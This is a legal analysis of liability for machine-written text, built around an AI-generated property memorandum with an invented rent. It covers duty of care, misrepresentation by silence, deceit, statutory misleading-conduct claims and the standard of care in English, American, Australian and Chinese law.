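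Version B is easy if the client sues. But suppose the buyer passed the memorandum to a bank, which lent £1.4m relying on the invented rent and could not recover it all. Whether the consultancy owed the bank a duty of care depends on what the consultancy knew. If the buyer had told it that the memorandum was for a loan application, the bank has a good argument under *Caparo* and § 552. If the buyer sent the memorandum on without telling the consultancy, the bank is in much the same position as the lender in *Ultramares*.

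### Why the website's reader usually fails

The website's operator in version C did not know the buyer existed, and may not have known the building was for sale. A bank, a neighbouring tenant negotiating a new lease, or a surveyor looking for comparable rents might have used the same page. This is close to what Lord Bridge meant by "general circulation".

The buyer can reasonably reply that an investment memorandum has little purpose except to help someone decide whether to invest, whereas Caparo used the accounts for something other than the audit's purpose. Only a few people will care about the rent of one building, and only one of them can buy it at a time, so the class is fairly small and the price limits the loss. The Restatement's example of 1,000 readers of property listings is a useful comparison, although the careless party there was selling the land.

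This reply would be strongest against a website that covered only buildings on the market and advertised its memoranda to investors, and weak against one that generated a page for every building in the city with no sale in mind. English courts have also shown less sympathy for investors than for people buying a home. In *Scullion v Bank of Scotland* (2011), a valuer working for a lender overstated the value and rent of a flat, but the Court of Appeal held that the valuer owed no duty to the buy-to-let investor who bought it. It reasoned that such investors were more likely than home buyers to get their own advice. A court would expect someone spending £2.0m on a commercial building to be at least as likely to do so.

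In England, a paid subscription would let the buyer sue in contract, like the consultancy's client. The terms would still matter, since a website might promise only access to a database and no research. American courts have been less receptive. In *Daniel v Dow Jones* (1987), a subscriber to an online news service lost money after reading a report that did not say its prices were in Canadian dollars. The New York City Civil Court saw no real difference between him and someone who had bought a newspaper, and dismissed his claim. By contrast, the German Federal Court of Justice in 1978 treated a subscription to a stock-market newsletter as partly a contract for advice.

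Whether a publisher answered a reader personally can matter more than whether the reader paid. In *De la Bere v Pearson* (1908), a newspaper invited readers to write in for financial advice. One reader asked for the name of a good stockbroker, and the editor put him in touch with an undischarged bankrupt, who took his money. The Court of Appeal held the newspaper liable, but had to find a contract to do so, rather artificially. Lord Devlin said in *Hedley Byrne* that the case was better explained on the basis that the newspaper had carelessly done something it had volunteered to do.

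The website's position would also change if it learned what the buyer was planning. After *Caparo*, the Court of Appeal held in *Morgan Crucible v Hill Samuel* (1991) that a company's directors and advisers might owe a duty to a bidder over financial statements issued during a takeover battle, because by then they knew who the bidder was and meant to influence it. The website in version C would probably be in a similar position if the buyer emailed, "I am about to offer £2.0m, is the rent right?" and it replied that the rent was right.

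### A personalised answer from a chatbot

Now suppose the website has a chatbot instead of a page. The buyer types the same question, and the chatbot replies that the rent is £140,000. Nobody who works for the website sees the exchange.

There is a good case for treating this as advice to one person. The buyer asked a question, disclosed the purpose and the price, and got an answer that nobody else would read. If an employee had sent it, the duty would be fairly clear. The website's operator also chose to offer answers when it could have offered none, a choice Lord Reid thought important. Wong argues that the way a provider markets its chatbot should help to define the duty, so one marketed as an "intelligent assistant" might have to give information and advice of the standard expected from a human secretary. By the same reasoning, a tool sold as a property analyst would have to meet a higher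 standard.

The website's operator would argue that its only decision was to switch the chatbot on, and that it knew nothing about this buyer or this deal. On that view, the chatbot is like a large reference book that assembles its pages on request. The operator never had the chance to consider the £2.0m purchase and decline to answer, as Heller could have done.

*Caparo* requires only an identifiable class and a known kind of transaction, which weakens this objection about knowledge. The UKJT accepted in its January 2026 draft that a developer could be liable for a chatbot's statements to a group such as visitors to a website, without knowing about the particular visitor or exactly what the chatbot had told them (HSF Kramer). Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) report that the core conclusions of the final statement are largely the same. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency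 trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's state of mind to decide what a party knew. By analogy, a court could ask what the website's operator expected people to use the chatbot for when setting it up.

The website has a better argument about its total liability, which has no limit even if each claim does. Suppose the chatbot answers 10,000 questions about rents every month, gets 1% of them wrong, and 1% of the wrong answers lead to an overpayment of £300,000. That is one such claim a month, or an average of £30 for every question answered. A surveyor can include the cost of insurance in the fee, which the operator of a free chatbot cannot do. Judges who worry about indeterminate liability may well see this as a new form of the same problem, even though each answer has only one reader.

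Whether a reader is owed a duty of care will probably depend mainly on how specialised the chatbot is. A free tool that invites investors to ask about particular buildings has a known class of users and a known purpose, and an English court could find a duty with little extension of *Caparo*. A duty is much harder to find for a general assistant that people also use for recipes and homework. The UKJT made a similar distinction between bespoke products and general-use models, although it was discussing the developer, whose liability raises further difficulties.

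### Whether machine authorship matters to duty

Using AI to do a job does not normally remove a duty that the person doing the job already owes. A&O Shearman relate the UKJT's example of a radiologist, who owes a duty to the patient whose scans they examine whether or not they use AI. Likewise, the consultancy in version B cannot argue that it owed its client less because a model wrote the memorandum.

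Whether AI wrote the content can matter when the duty of care depends on an assumption of responsibility. According to Slaughter and May, the UKJT thought that someone who merely passes on AI output, and presents it as AI output, probably has no responsibility for its accuracy. An issuer that conceals its use of AI may therefore owe a duty that it would not have owed had it disclosed that use, and it cannot escape that duty by revealing later that it had no research team.

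Automation can also help the defendant. An analyst who spends a week on one building usually knows who wants the memorandum and why, whereas a website that generates 50,000 of them overnight may know nothing about its readers. Under *Caparo* this ignorance counts in the website's favour, even though it results from publishing so much with so little attention. The website may lose this advantage if it studies its own traffic. The surveyors in *Smith v Eric S Bush* did not need to know each buyer personally to owe a duty of care, because they knew that most house buyers relied on the lender's valuation. A website whose records showed that investors regularly read a memorandum and then made an offer would find it harder to deny knowing how its pages were used.

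## Whether silence about machine authorship is a misrepresentation

The memorandum misled the buyer about the rent and about where the figure came from, since no research team had produced it. A buyer who can prove that the rent was wrong already has a false statement to sue on and may not need to mention the memorandum's authorship. But a claim based on the rent can fail if the seller honestly believed the figure or a disclaimer covers it. Other parts of the memorandum, such as "good prospects for rental growth", may be opinions that nobody can prove false. A seller with no research team can hardly have honestly believed that its research team wrote the memorandum.

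The words "by our research team" are an express claim, and they can be a misrepresentation if they are false. Most machine-generated text includes no such statement. When a firm sends it out on its own letterhead without mentioning AI, the reader has to argue that the silence was misleading.

### When silence is misleading

People negotiating a deal do not generally have to volunteer what they know. In *Keates v Cadogan* (1851), a landlord knew that his house was dangerously dilapidated when he let it to a tenant who wanted to move in at once. The tenant's claim failed because the landlord had made no statement about the house's condition. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *Ollerman v. O'Rourke Co., Inc* (1980), linked this rule to the individualism of nineteenth-century business, in which traders were expected to look after themselves and could profit from knowledge they had lawfully acquired.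 If the rule had no exceptions, a firm could send out machine-written text without disclosing how it was made.

The exception most useful to the buyer is the half-truth, a statement that is accurate but misleads because of what it leaves out. In *Dimmock v Hallett* (1866), the sale particulars of an estate stated that tenants were paying rent for its farms but omitted that they had given notice to leave. A website that truthfully introduces its analysts beside memoranda that none of them has seen would be doing something similar.

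Conduct can also amount to a statement. The Spice Girls filmed a commercial for the scooter maker Aprilia in May 1998, already knowing that one of the five planned to leave. The Court of Appeal held in *Spice Girls v Aprilia* (2002) that by taking part together they had represented that they knew of no such plan. In *Gordon v Selico* (1986), a contractor covered up dry rot before the sale of a flat, and the Court of Appeal treated the cover-up as a fraudulent statement that the flat had no dry rot. A firm that ran its memoranda through software designed to disguise machine writing would be in a much weaker position than one that never raised the subject.

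A speaker must also correct an earlier statement that has stopped being true. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his practice accurately said that it earned £2,000 a year, then fell ill and lost most of his patients before the buyer signed. The Court of Appeal held that he should have told the buyer. Likewise, a seller who says in March that surveyors write all its memoranda, and replaces the surveyors with a model in April, should tell a buyer before the buyer signs in May.

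Relationships of trust create wider duties to speak. A solicitor or trustee, for example, must usually tell a client about facts that bear on the client's decision. The consultancy in version B may not owe duties as strict as a trustee's, but it works for the buyer, so its silence is harder to excuse than the seller's. A&O Shearman report the UKJT's view that a professional who is not open with a client about using AI may be in breach of duty. HSF Kramer summarise the January 2026 draft as adding that openness would not excuse a professional whose work was otherwise substandard.

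### Section 551 of the Restatement

American courts often use a list in section 551 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. It treats a person who stays silent in a business transaction as having denied the undisclosed fact, but only if that person had a duty to take reasonable care to disclose it. One party owes the other that duty if:

- a relationship of trust entitles the other party to know the fact;
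- the fact would stop a partial or ambiguous statement from misleading;
- the fact has come to light since an earlier statement and makes it untrue or misleading;
- the speaker made a false statement without expecting anyone to act on it, and now learns that the other party is about to do so in a deal with the speaker;
- the fact is basic to the transaction, and the speaker knows that the other party is mistaken about it and would reasonably expect to hear the truth.

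The Restatement's commentary defines a basic fact as one that goes to the essence of what the parties are bargaining for. A fact that only makes the bargain more attractive may be material, but it is not basic. In the sale of a building, the identity of the memorandum's author is at most material, so the seller in version A would probably have no duty to disclose it under the last item on the list. In the consultancy's contract, the author's identity could well be basic, because a client who hires analysts is paying for analysts' work. Under American law, the consultancy would therefore have more reason than the seller to disclose its use of AI, whatever the contract said about methods.

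Courts have sometimes gone beyond the Restatement. In the Wisconsin case, Roy Ollerman bought a building plot from a property developer for $12,600, and his excavation uncapped a hidden well. He said he spent $2,722.04 trying to stop the water and incurred another $10,575 changing and correcting the building plans. The court allowed his claim to proceed, holding that a developer selling a residential plot must tell a non-commercial buyer about known, material facts that the buyer could not readily discover. Machine authorship is hidden in much the same way, and the issuer knows about it. But a commercial investor putting in £2.0m is not the inexperienced buyer the court wanted to protect, and could have asked who wrote the memorandum.

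Carelessness can be enough for liability in some American cases. According to *Negligent Nondisclosure*, a section of an American law book, a defendant who discloses some facts and negligently omits others is liable if the omission creates a false impression. This rule would help a reader sue a firm whose marketing department described its analysts without finding out that they no longer wrote anything.

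### The argument that undisclosed machine text misrepresents its origin

A reader who has nothing but silence to complain about could put the case like this:

1. By issuing a text in its own name, a firm implies that a person wrote it or checked it.
2. Nobody did.
3. This mattered to the reader.
4. The reader acted on it.

Whether a firm's name implies anything about a human author depends on the kind of document. Bank customers don't assume that a clerk typed their statement, and a letter from a senior partner may be the work of a trainee. Readers' assumptions also change as they see more firms using AI. In *Geest v Fyffes* (1999), Mr Justice Colman suggested asking whether a reasonable person would naturally assume that the true state of affairs did not exist, and that someone would necessarily have mentioned it if it did. In 2021, an investor might well have assumed that software had not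 written a property memorandum, and that the firm would have said so if it had. By 2026, many investors would at least suspect that software had written the first draft.

It is easier to argue that the firm implied somebody had *checked* the text, or had some other basis for it. In *Smith v Land and House Property Corporation* (1884), the seller of a hotel called its tenant "most desirable" although he was behind with the rent. The Court of Appeal held that a seller who knows the facts better than the buyer often implies that facts justify such an opinion. In *Nottingham Patent Brick v Butler* (1886), a solicitor told a buyer that he was not aware of any restrictions on the use of the land. This was true, but only because he had not read the deeds, and the court let the buyer withdraw from the contract.

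The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about opinions in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if it has not consulted a lawyer, since a reasonable investor would expect the company to have done more before saying so. If an opinion can imply some inquiry, so can a flat statement that the rent is £140,000. This reasoning weakens the case for a special rule for AI, because it makes machine authorship almost irrelevant: an analyst who guessed the rent would have misled the buyer in the same way.

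The firm may also argue that somebody did check the text. Perhaps an employee spent two minutes looking for spelling mistakes, or compared the rent with a figure from another chatbot. Courts are reluctant to infer vague or elaborate claims from silence, and "a person checked this" is vague because it could mean that somebody opened the lease or only glanced at the page. The reader's best answer is to limit the implied claim to the facts that anyone checking a property memorandum would check, including the rent.

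The objection that authorship did not matter is harder to answer, because an investor wants to know the rent, and £140,000 would have been just as useful from a machine if it had been right. But readers who cannot check a figure often judge it by who produced it, and a research team that has supposedly read the lease is a better source than a model that has not. Under section 538 of the American Restatement, a fact is material if a reasonable person would consider it important, or if the speaker knows that the reader does. A buyer who told the seller, "I don't use anything written by AI", would have little trouble showing that authorship was material.

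Finally, the firm may argue that the reader never thought about authorship and so cannot have acted on any belief about it. In *Leeds City Council v Barclays* (2021), councils claimed that a bank had implied it was setting an interest-rate benchmark honestly. The High Court struck out their claims because nobody at the councils had consciously understood the bank to be saying so. In *Credit Suisse Life (Bermuda) v Ivanishvili* (2025), the Privy Council held that deceit does not require this awareness. Privy Council decisions do not strictly bind English courts but carry great weight. This one helps readers of undisclosed machine text, who are misled because the question of authorship never occurs to them. They must still show that knowing the truth would have changed what they did.

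### A byline, a web page, an edited draft and an accurate text

Suppose the memorandum is signed "Helen Marsh, senior property analyst", and Helen Marsh does not exist. The byline is itself a false statement, so the buyer no longer needs to show that silence implied one. In November 2023 the news site Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews under invented authors with AI-generated portraits. The magazine's publisher blamed a supplier and said the supplier had assured it that humans wrote the articles. Even if humans did write them, the authors' names and faces were false. A pen name normally hides a real writer, which weakens any defence that invented bylines are just common and harmless pen names. Helen Marsh's job title also implies expertise that nobody applied to the building.

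If an unsigned page appears on a free website that says nothing about who wrote it or how, a court would probably not treat the silence as a claim that a person had checked the page. There is no partial statement to complete and no relationship of trust. A reader might assume that someone had checked the page, but many websites publish data automatically. The reader would therefore have to base any claim on the false rent figure itself. This could change if another page on the site promised, for example, that "experienced surveyors review every report".

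If an analyst rewrites most of a machine's draft and checks its figures against the lease, any implied claim that a person wrote or checked it is substantially true. The authorship argument then fails, even if a third of the sentences are still the model's. But if the analyst spends a day improving the style and leaves in an invented rent, the figure the buyer most needed, the byline would be honest but the implied claim that someone had checked the report would be false.

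Now suppose the undisclosed text is accurate. The rent really is £140,000, the building is worth the £2.0m the buyer pays, and its value later falls with the market to £1.5m. The buyer discovers that a model wrote the memorandum. The buyer has lost money, but not because of any error about the building in the memorandum. Lord Halsbury, in the House of Lords' decision in *Derry v Peek* (1889), repeated an old saying that neither "fraud without damage" nor damage without fraud supports a claim in deceit. A negligence claim would also fail, because no careless error caused the loss.

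Even if the memorandum is accurate, the seller in version A is still at risk. A buyer who still owns the building could ask to rescind the purchase without proving a loss. Section 2(2) of the *Misrepresentation Act 1967* allows a court to award damages instead of rescission, but not when the misrepresentation was fraudulent. A seller who knowingly invented a research team could therefore enable the buyer to undo the purchase after prices fell. The buyer would still have to persuade the court that the false authorship had influenced the purchase, and the seller would probably point out that the buyer complained only after the fall in prices.

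In version B, where the text is accurate, the consequence is more modest. If the consultancy promised research by its staff but supplied a model's output, the client can claim breach of contract and might recover part of the fee.

### Deceit and unchecked output

Deceit appeals to claimants partly because it does not require a duty of care. The buyer in version C, who would usually fail in negligence, could sue a dishonest website operator if the operator intended readers like the buyer to act on what it published. That intention requirement is still a real limit. In *Peek v Gurney* (1873), the House of Lords held that directors who issued a false prospectus to attract subscribers for new shares were not liable to someone who later bought shares on the market. The website operator would argue that it wanted visitors to look at its advertisements and did not intend anyone to buy a building.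 The same argument would sound unconvincing from the publisher of an investment memorandum.

Dishonesty is the harder requirement. In the main speech in *Derry v Peek*, Lord Herschell thought recklessness was one form of lacking belief, because someone who does not care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it. The speaker's motive does not matter. A publisher who invents an analyst to make a page look professional is knowingly making a false statement about the analyst, even if the publisher thinks the figures are right.

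Carelessness is different, which is why the tramway directors won. Lord Herschell noted that a general reporting to the Board of Trade, whose consent the company still needed, had made the same mistake. He reached his conclusion "with some reluctance" because he thought people who invite the public to invest ought to be careful, but he said it was for the legislature to make carelessness actionable. Parliament did so for company directors the following year.

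An employee who believes the rent stated in a machine-written memorandum because it looks plausible is not committing deceit, however foolish the belief, but a judge may doubt that the employee really held it. Lord Herschell said that the grounds for an alleged belief are an important test of whether it was genuine, and that a person who shuts his eyes to the facts, or purposely avoids inquiring, has no honest belief. A manager who forbids staff to compare the memoranda with the leases because half of them would need rewriting would have serious difficulty claiming an honest belief in them.

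Many cases will fall between these two. Someone who sends out a memorandum unread has no belief about this building's rent, but may sincerely believe that the software is reliable. Business people often rely on systems in this way. A finance director signs accounts without checking each of the thousands of figures in them, and this is not normally considered fraud. An English court would probably accept a general belief of this kind if it was genuine and covered the task in question. It would be less likely to do so if the sender knew that the model often invented rents.

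A known error rate makes honest belief harder to assess. Suppose a website publishes 50,000 memoranda after a test showing that 2% of the rents are invented. Its operator knows that about 1,000 of them are false, but can honestly say of any one memorandum that it is probably right. No English court seems to have decided whether that is an honest belief. It probably is at 2%, but that would be hard to defend at 30%. The American rule is better suited to the question. Under section 526 of the Restatement, a statement is fraudulent if its maker lacks the confidence in its accuracy that the statement implies, or knows that they lack the basis it implies. An unqualified "the annual rent is £140,000" implies considerable confidence, and "by our research team" implies that the statement was based on research.

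A company may also escape liability in deceit because no one person in it knows all the relevant facts. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew about its history of subsidence, but the estate agent who described it to the buyers did not. The Court of Appeal held that the owner was not liable in deceit, because neither of them had been dishonest. Similarly, a firm's engineers may know how often the model produces false rent figures but not what the sales staff tell buyers, and the sales staff may not know the error rate. The buyer would have to find one person who knew enough to have been dishonest, or show that managers deliberately kept the sales staff ignorant.

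The UKJT accepted that a chatbot's false statement could lead to liability in deceit, but only if the developer or user intended the false output or was "reckless about whether it was true or false", and also intended that someone would believe it (quoted in Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). This wording leaves out Lord Herschell's category of statements made without belief in their truth. The omission may not mean much, because he treated recklessness and lack of belief as overlapping. But a defendant could use it to argue that publishing unread text is not enough on its own to establish deceit.

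That argument should not succeed. A&O Shearman report the UKJT's view that deceit does not necessarily require a person to have reviewed each output. In that view, people must still have been sufficiently involved in setting the system's parameters or objectives, or in deploying it. If review were always required, a fraudster could avoid liability by instructing a model to exaggerate every rent and never reading the results. Slaughter and May describe the requirement as either sufficient knowledge of the representation's parameters or recklessness. An instruction to "state a rent even if you cannot find one" would be strong evidence of either.

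### Section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967

The buyer in version A can usually avoid this inquiry into the seller's honesty by relying on section 2(1). That section makes the seller liable as if the statement had been fraudulent, unless the seller proves that it "had reasonable ground to believe and did believe", until the contract was made, that the facts stated were true.

*Howard Marine v Ogden* (1978) shows how hard it can be to prove reasonable grounds for a statement. The owners of two barges told a contractor that each could carry 1,600 tonnes. Their manager had relied on his memory of a figure in Lloyd's Register, which was normally reliable but wrong in this case. The shipping documents, which he had seen, gave a capacity of about 1,055 tonnes. The Court of Appeal held by a majority that the owners had not proved reasonable grounds for preferring the register to the documents.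 A seller who stated a building's rent from a language model's output rather than from the lease in its own files would have an even weaker defence, since few people would call the model a normally reliable source for that figure.

Under section 2(1), the seller must prove that it actually believed the statement and had reasonable grounds for doing so, which is difficult if it sent out the memorandum unread. Doubt about whether the seller believed the rent figure therefore helps the buyer, whereas in deceit it may help the seller, because the buyer has to prove dishonesty. The seller could again say that it believed the software was generally reliable, but it would have to prove that it held this belief and that the belief was reasonable for this kind of figure. The defence would fail for the words "by our research team" if the seller knew it had no such team.

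Section 2(1) affects damages as well as the burden of proof. In *Royscot Trust v Rogerson* (1991), the Court of Appeal took the Act's reference to fraud literally and assessed damages under the section as it would in deceit. Academics have criticised the decision for treating a careless seller like a dishonest one, but no higher court has overruled it.

Section 2(1) does not help the buyer in version B. The buyer made the contract with the consultancy before the memorandum arrived, so the false rent cannot have induced it. The false rent did induce the purchase, but the seller had not misstated anything. The section could apply if the consultancy had won the work by falsely saying that human surveyors researched every building, but the claim would then be about the decision to hire the consultancy. In version C there is usually no contract with the website.

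### Statutes on misleading conduct

Some statutes bypass most of these distinctions. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits conduct in trade or commerce that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to mislead or deceive. A claimant can recover loss caused by the conduct without proving dishonesty, carelessness or a duty of care. Despite the law's name, businesses can also sue under the section, and often do. A seller who honestly and carefully repeated the false rent figure the model generated could therefore be liable.

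Silence can breach section 18 if the circumstances create a reasonable expectation that the other party would mention a fact if it existed. The High Court of Australia warned in *Miller v BMW Australia Finance* (2010) that the section does not generally require a commercial party to volunteer information to protect another from its own carelessness. That warning might count against an investor who never asked who wrote an AI-generated memorandum, but not against one who read "by our research team" on it, because those words are positively misleading.

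Issuers could also argue that they only passed information on. In *Butcher v Lachlan Elder Realty* (2004), buyers paid A$1.36m for a waterside property after an estate agent gave them a brochure with a misleading survey diagram. A majority of the High Court held that the agent had not engaged in misleading conduct, because it was plainly passing on someone else's diagram and had disclaimed responsibility for its accuracy. A firm can make the same argument if it openly passes on AI output, but not if it presents the output as its own research. The website in version C may have a different defence, since section 19 exempts many publications by businesses that provide information. The exemption does not cover advertisements, so this defence would depend on whether the memorandum was independent information or part of an effort to sell the building.

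Every American state has a statute against deceptive trade practices, and most let private claimants sue. The statutes vary so much that the same memorandum could support a good claim in one state and none in another. New York's general statute requires conduct aimed at consumers at large, but not an intention to deceive. Illinois expressly covers concealing or omitting a material fact if the defendant intended others to rely on it. Massachusetts lets businesses sue each other and allows double or triple damages for knowing violations. Texas excludes most transactions over $500,000 unless they involve a home, which would rule out a building at this price. These statutes are therefore more promising for someone who paid $40 for a useless machine-written guidebook than for the buyer of an office block.

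Federal securities law is stricter about silence. If the buyer had invested in shares instead of a building, a claim might have fallen under Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits false statements of material fact and omissions that make other statements misleading. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the rule in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored oil, including a type with a sulphur content of nearly 3%. An international regulation would limit the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the regulation in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its share price fell by 41%.

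An investor, Moab, argued that a separate securities rule required Macquarie to disclose the regulation, and that investors could therefore sue over its silence. The court unanimously disagreed. It distinguished a half-truth, which leaves out information needed to qualify something the speaker said, from a pure omission, in which the speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no special meaning. Private investors can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) for half-truths but not for pure omissions. Even breaching a legal duty to disclose does not create a claim under that rule unless the omission makes a statement misleading.

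On this reasoning, an investor could not sue under Rule 10b-5(b) merely because a company failed to disclose that AI had written its market commentary, even if another law required that disclosure. The investor would have a stronger claim if the company had advertised its "team of forty analysts", because the investor could then identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The court did not decide how closely the omitted fact must relate to the statement, which is likely to be the main dispute in such a case.

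### The Hangzhou judgment on fake product posts

A Chinese court has considered a case about text that was misleading because it wasn't based on human experience. Jiang (2026) reports in *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* that two companies ran a writing tool that produced product recommendations and travel guides in the style of a well-known social media platform. Users pressed a "one-click creation" button and received several hundred words ready to post. Paid memberships cost between 40 and 168 yuan. The platform, whose rules call for authentic experiences, sued for unfair competition.

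The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered the companies to pay the platform 100,000 yuan (about $14,700). According to the OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled*, it also ordered them to stop the service. The companies had argued that their tool was neutral technology, but assistant judge Zhang Zongbin replied that the way people apply a technology need not be neutral. The factors he described included that the companies had induced users, for profit, to publish posts not based on real experience.

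The court treated the false origin as harmful without needing to find that any product was bad. A post praising an excellent hotel would still be fake if its supposed guest had never stayed there. But the court was protecting the platform's commercial interest in a collection of authentic posts. A reader who bought something because of a fake post would have had to bring a separate claim and prove a personal loss.

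American regulators have been less certain that the maker of a writing tool should be held responsible for such posts. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission barred Rytr from offering an AI service that generated detailed customer reviews from very little input. In December 2025 the Commission set the order aside because it concluded that its complaint had not established a violation.

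## What reasonable care requires of those who issue machine-written text

A defendant who owed the buyer a duty of care is in breach of duty if they took less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. Whether the defendant took reasonable care is also the question under the consultancy's contract in version B. Much the same question arises in version A, when the seller has to prove reasonable grounds for believing the rent figure was true.

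A false figure does not prove carelessness on its own, since careful people also make mistakes. Because a model cannot be careless, the buyer has to show that someone was careless before or after the model generated the false rent figure.

### The decisions a court would examine

Bristows' *Can AI be sued*, a summary of the UKJT's January 2026 draft, says courts will look at testing, the design of guardrails (limits built into the system) and whether anyone should have used AI for the task at all. The final statement is more specific about professionals. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports that the UKJT expects them to investigate a system before using it on client work, particularly if it is new or comes from an untested provider. They must also ensure that it has been tested enough for the task and be able to explain to clients in broad terms how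 it works. A professional who does not oversee the output is "likely to be found negligent". Legal IT Insider lists choosing an unsuitable model as another possible failure.

For the property memorandum, reasonable care starts with the choice of tool. A general chatbot without access to the lease has no basis for stating the rent, so relying on it for that figure is careless, however well it does other work. Using a tool that retrieves and quotes the relevant lease clause is much easier to defend.

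The firm can test such a tool on buildings whose rents it already knows. A test on 50 buildings would expose a bad tool but would not prove that a tool is good, because a tool with an error rate of nearly 6% still has about a 5% chance of getting all 50 right. To be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 1%, the firm would need to see the tool get about 300 buildings right without a mistake.

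Instructions can cause errors too. A template that requires the model to fill in every field can lead it to make up whatever it cannot find. An instruction to leave the rent blank unless the model can cite a document is easy to add, but somebody still has to check that the model follows it.

Finally, a firm that learns of an error has to act on it. If the tenant writes to say that the rent is £119,000 and the firm leaves the memorandum online for another two months, the firm can no longer blame the model. It should also check other memoranda it produced in the same way, because whatever caused one false rent has probably caused other errors like it.

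### How the professional standard is set

In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors had not given him a relaxant drug. Competent doctors disagreed about whether to use one, and he lost his claim. According to Legal Futures' *The evolving standard*, the resulting rule is that professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of opinion in their profession accepts as proper. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho* (1998) that this opinion must withstand logical analysis.

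Judges rely mainly on expert witnesses to learn what a profession accepts. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce expects courts to hear such evidence about AI and to take account of any guidance from regulators. The Taskforce calls the standard of care "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". An experienced commercial surveyor might therefore give evidence about how consultancies confirm the rent of a let building.

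That evidence is unlikely to help the consultancy. *Bolam* protects professionals where competent people differ, as they do about what a building is worth. In *K/S Lincoln v CB Richard Ellis Hotels* (2010), the High Court suggested that a careful valuer's figure might be wrong by up to 5% for a standard house, 10% for a one-off property and 15% for one with exceptional features. But the rent is a fact recorded in the lease and any later rent review, and it is hard to imagine a responsible body of surveyors stating it without checking either.

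A consultancy that sends out unchecked AI text would not escape liability merely by showing that every other consultancy does the same. Simmons & Simmons warn in *AI x Dispute Resolution* that a common practice may not protect a firm if the practice is itself careless. The Privy Council reached that conclusion about solicitors in *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984). A lender's solicitors in Hong Kong had paid the loan money to the seller's solicitor in return for his promise to send the documents, and he disappeared with the money. Most solicitors in Hong Kong completed purchases this way, but the practice carried an obvious risk that they could easily have avoided.

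A court could well hold the seller in version A to the standard of someone with research skills, even if it is not a professional researcher, because a seller that attributes a memorandum to "our research team" is claiming those skills. The jeweller in *Phillips v William Whiteley* (1938) had not claimed to be a surgeon, so when a customer developed an infection after he pierced her ears, the court judged him by the standards of jewellers, not surgeons.

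### Invented citations and the duty to check

In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in London dealt with two unrelated cases together and considered how carefully lawyers must check AI output. Law360's *Bar Council Flags AI Pitfalls After High Court Rebuke* summarises the facts. In one, a pupil (trainee) barrister had cited five fake cases, which she admitted might have come from AI-generated summaries of search results. In the other, a solicitor had produced a witness statement with 18 fictional cases after relying on his client's research.

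The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they are responsible for checking a trainee's work. By the same reasoning, a consultancy that buys memoranda from a supplier could hardly defend itself by saying that the supplier had used the AI.

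An earlier judge in the pupil barrister's case had said it would have been negligent to put unchecked AI text into a court document, although he could not determine whether she had used AI. He ordered her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the other side's costs.

Neither decision concerned a client's claim for lost money, and lawyers owe the court special duties that a property consultancy does not owe its clients. But anyone with access to a legal database can quickly check whether a case exists, and the consultancy could confirm the rent almost as easily.

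Professional bodies turn such rulings into guidance. According to Solicitors Journal's *Generative AI and the Irreducible Duty*, the Law Society cites *Ayinde* when it tells solicitors to take "positive steps" to ensure that what they file is accurate and comes from genuine sources. In March 2026, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors brought in a professional standard on AI that requires members to assess whether AI output is reliable and to record their reasons. An expert witness will usually start with such guidance, and a surveyor who ignored it would need a good explanation, but it does not settle whether someone was negligent.

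### Negligence in not using AI

A professional can also be negligent for failing to use AI. The UKJT treats AI as a tool like any other, and asks whether a reasonable professional "of a comparable rank/specialism" should have used it. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out its three examples:

- a radiologist does not use an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours;
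- an auditor does not use AI to look for fraud among so many similar transactions that people could not review them individually;
- a solicitor does not advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a large volume of documents.

American law took a similar position on an earlier technology. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm they would have avoided had they carried working radios and heard the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand found the tugs unseaworthy anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

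English courts would probably move more slowly, since under *Bolam* they give more weight to what professionals actually do. Firms also differ greatly in what they can afford, so a sole practitioner may not have to buy what a national firm buys. Because of these differences, DAC Beachcroft doubt that anyone can yet predict how the standard will develop.

A consultancy asked about one building does not need AI to read one lease. If it had to check 3,000 leases in a fortnight, its position would be much like the auditor's, and a client who lost money because tired staff missed a break clause (a right to end a lease early) might well complain that the firm had not used AI. A firm that bans AI altogether because of an invented rent may therefore reduce one risk of negligence but create another.

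### Error rates and foreseeability

People have to guard only against harm they could reasonably have foreseen, and courts judge this by what was known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were left paralysed after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass containers. The hospital was not negligent, because nobody knew in 1947, when the accident happened, that this was possible.

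No firm could plausibly claim in 2026 that it did not know language models invent things. The hallucination rate was about 30% on HalluHard, but the newest models invented almost no references in the Stanford tests. If that second result holds in ordinary use, invented references from the newest models will become harder to foresee, but a firm that keeps an old model to save money will not be able to rely on the newer models' record.

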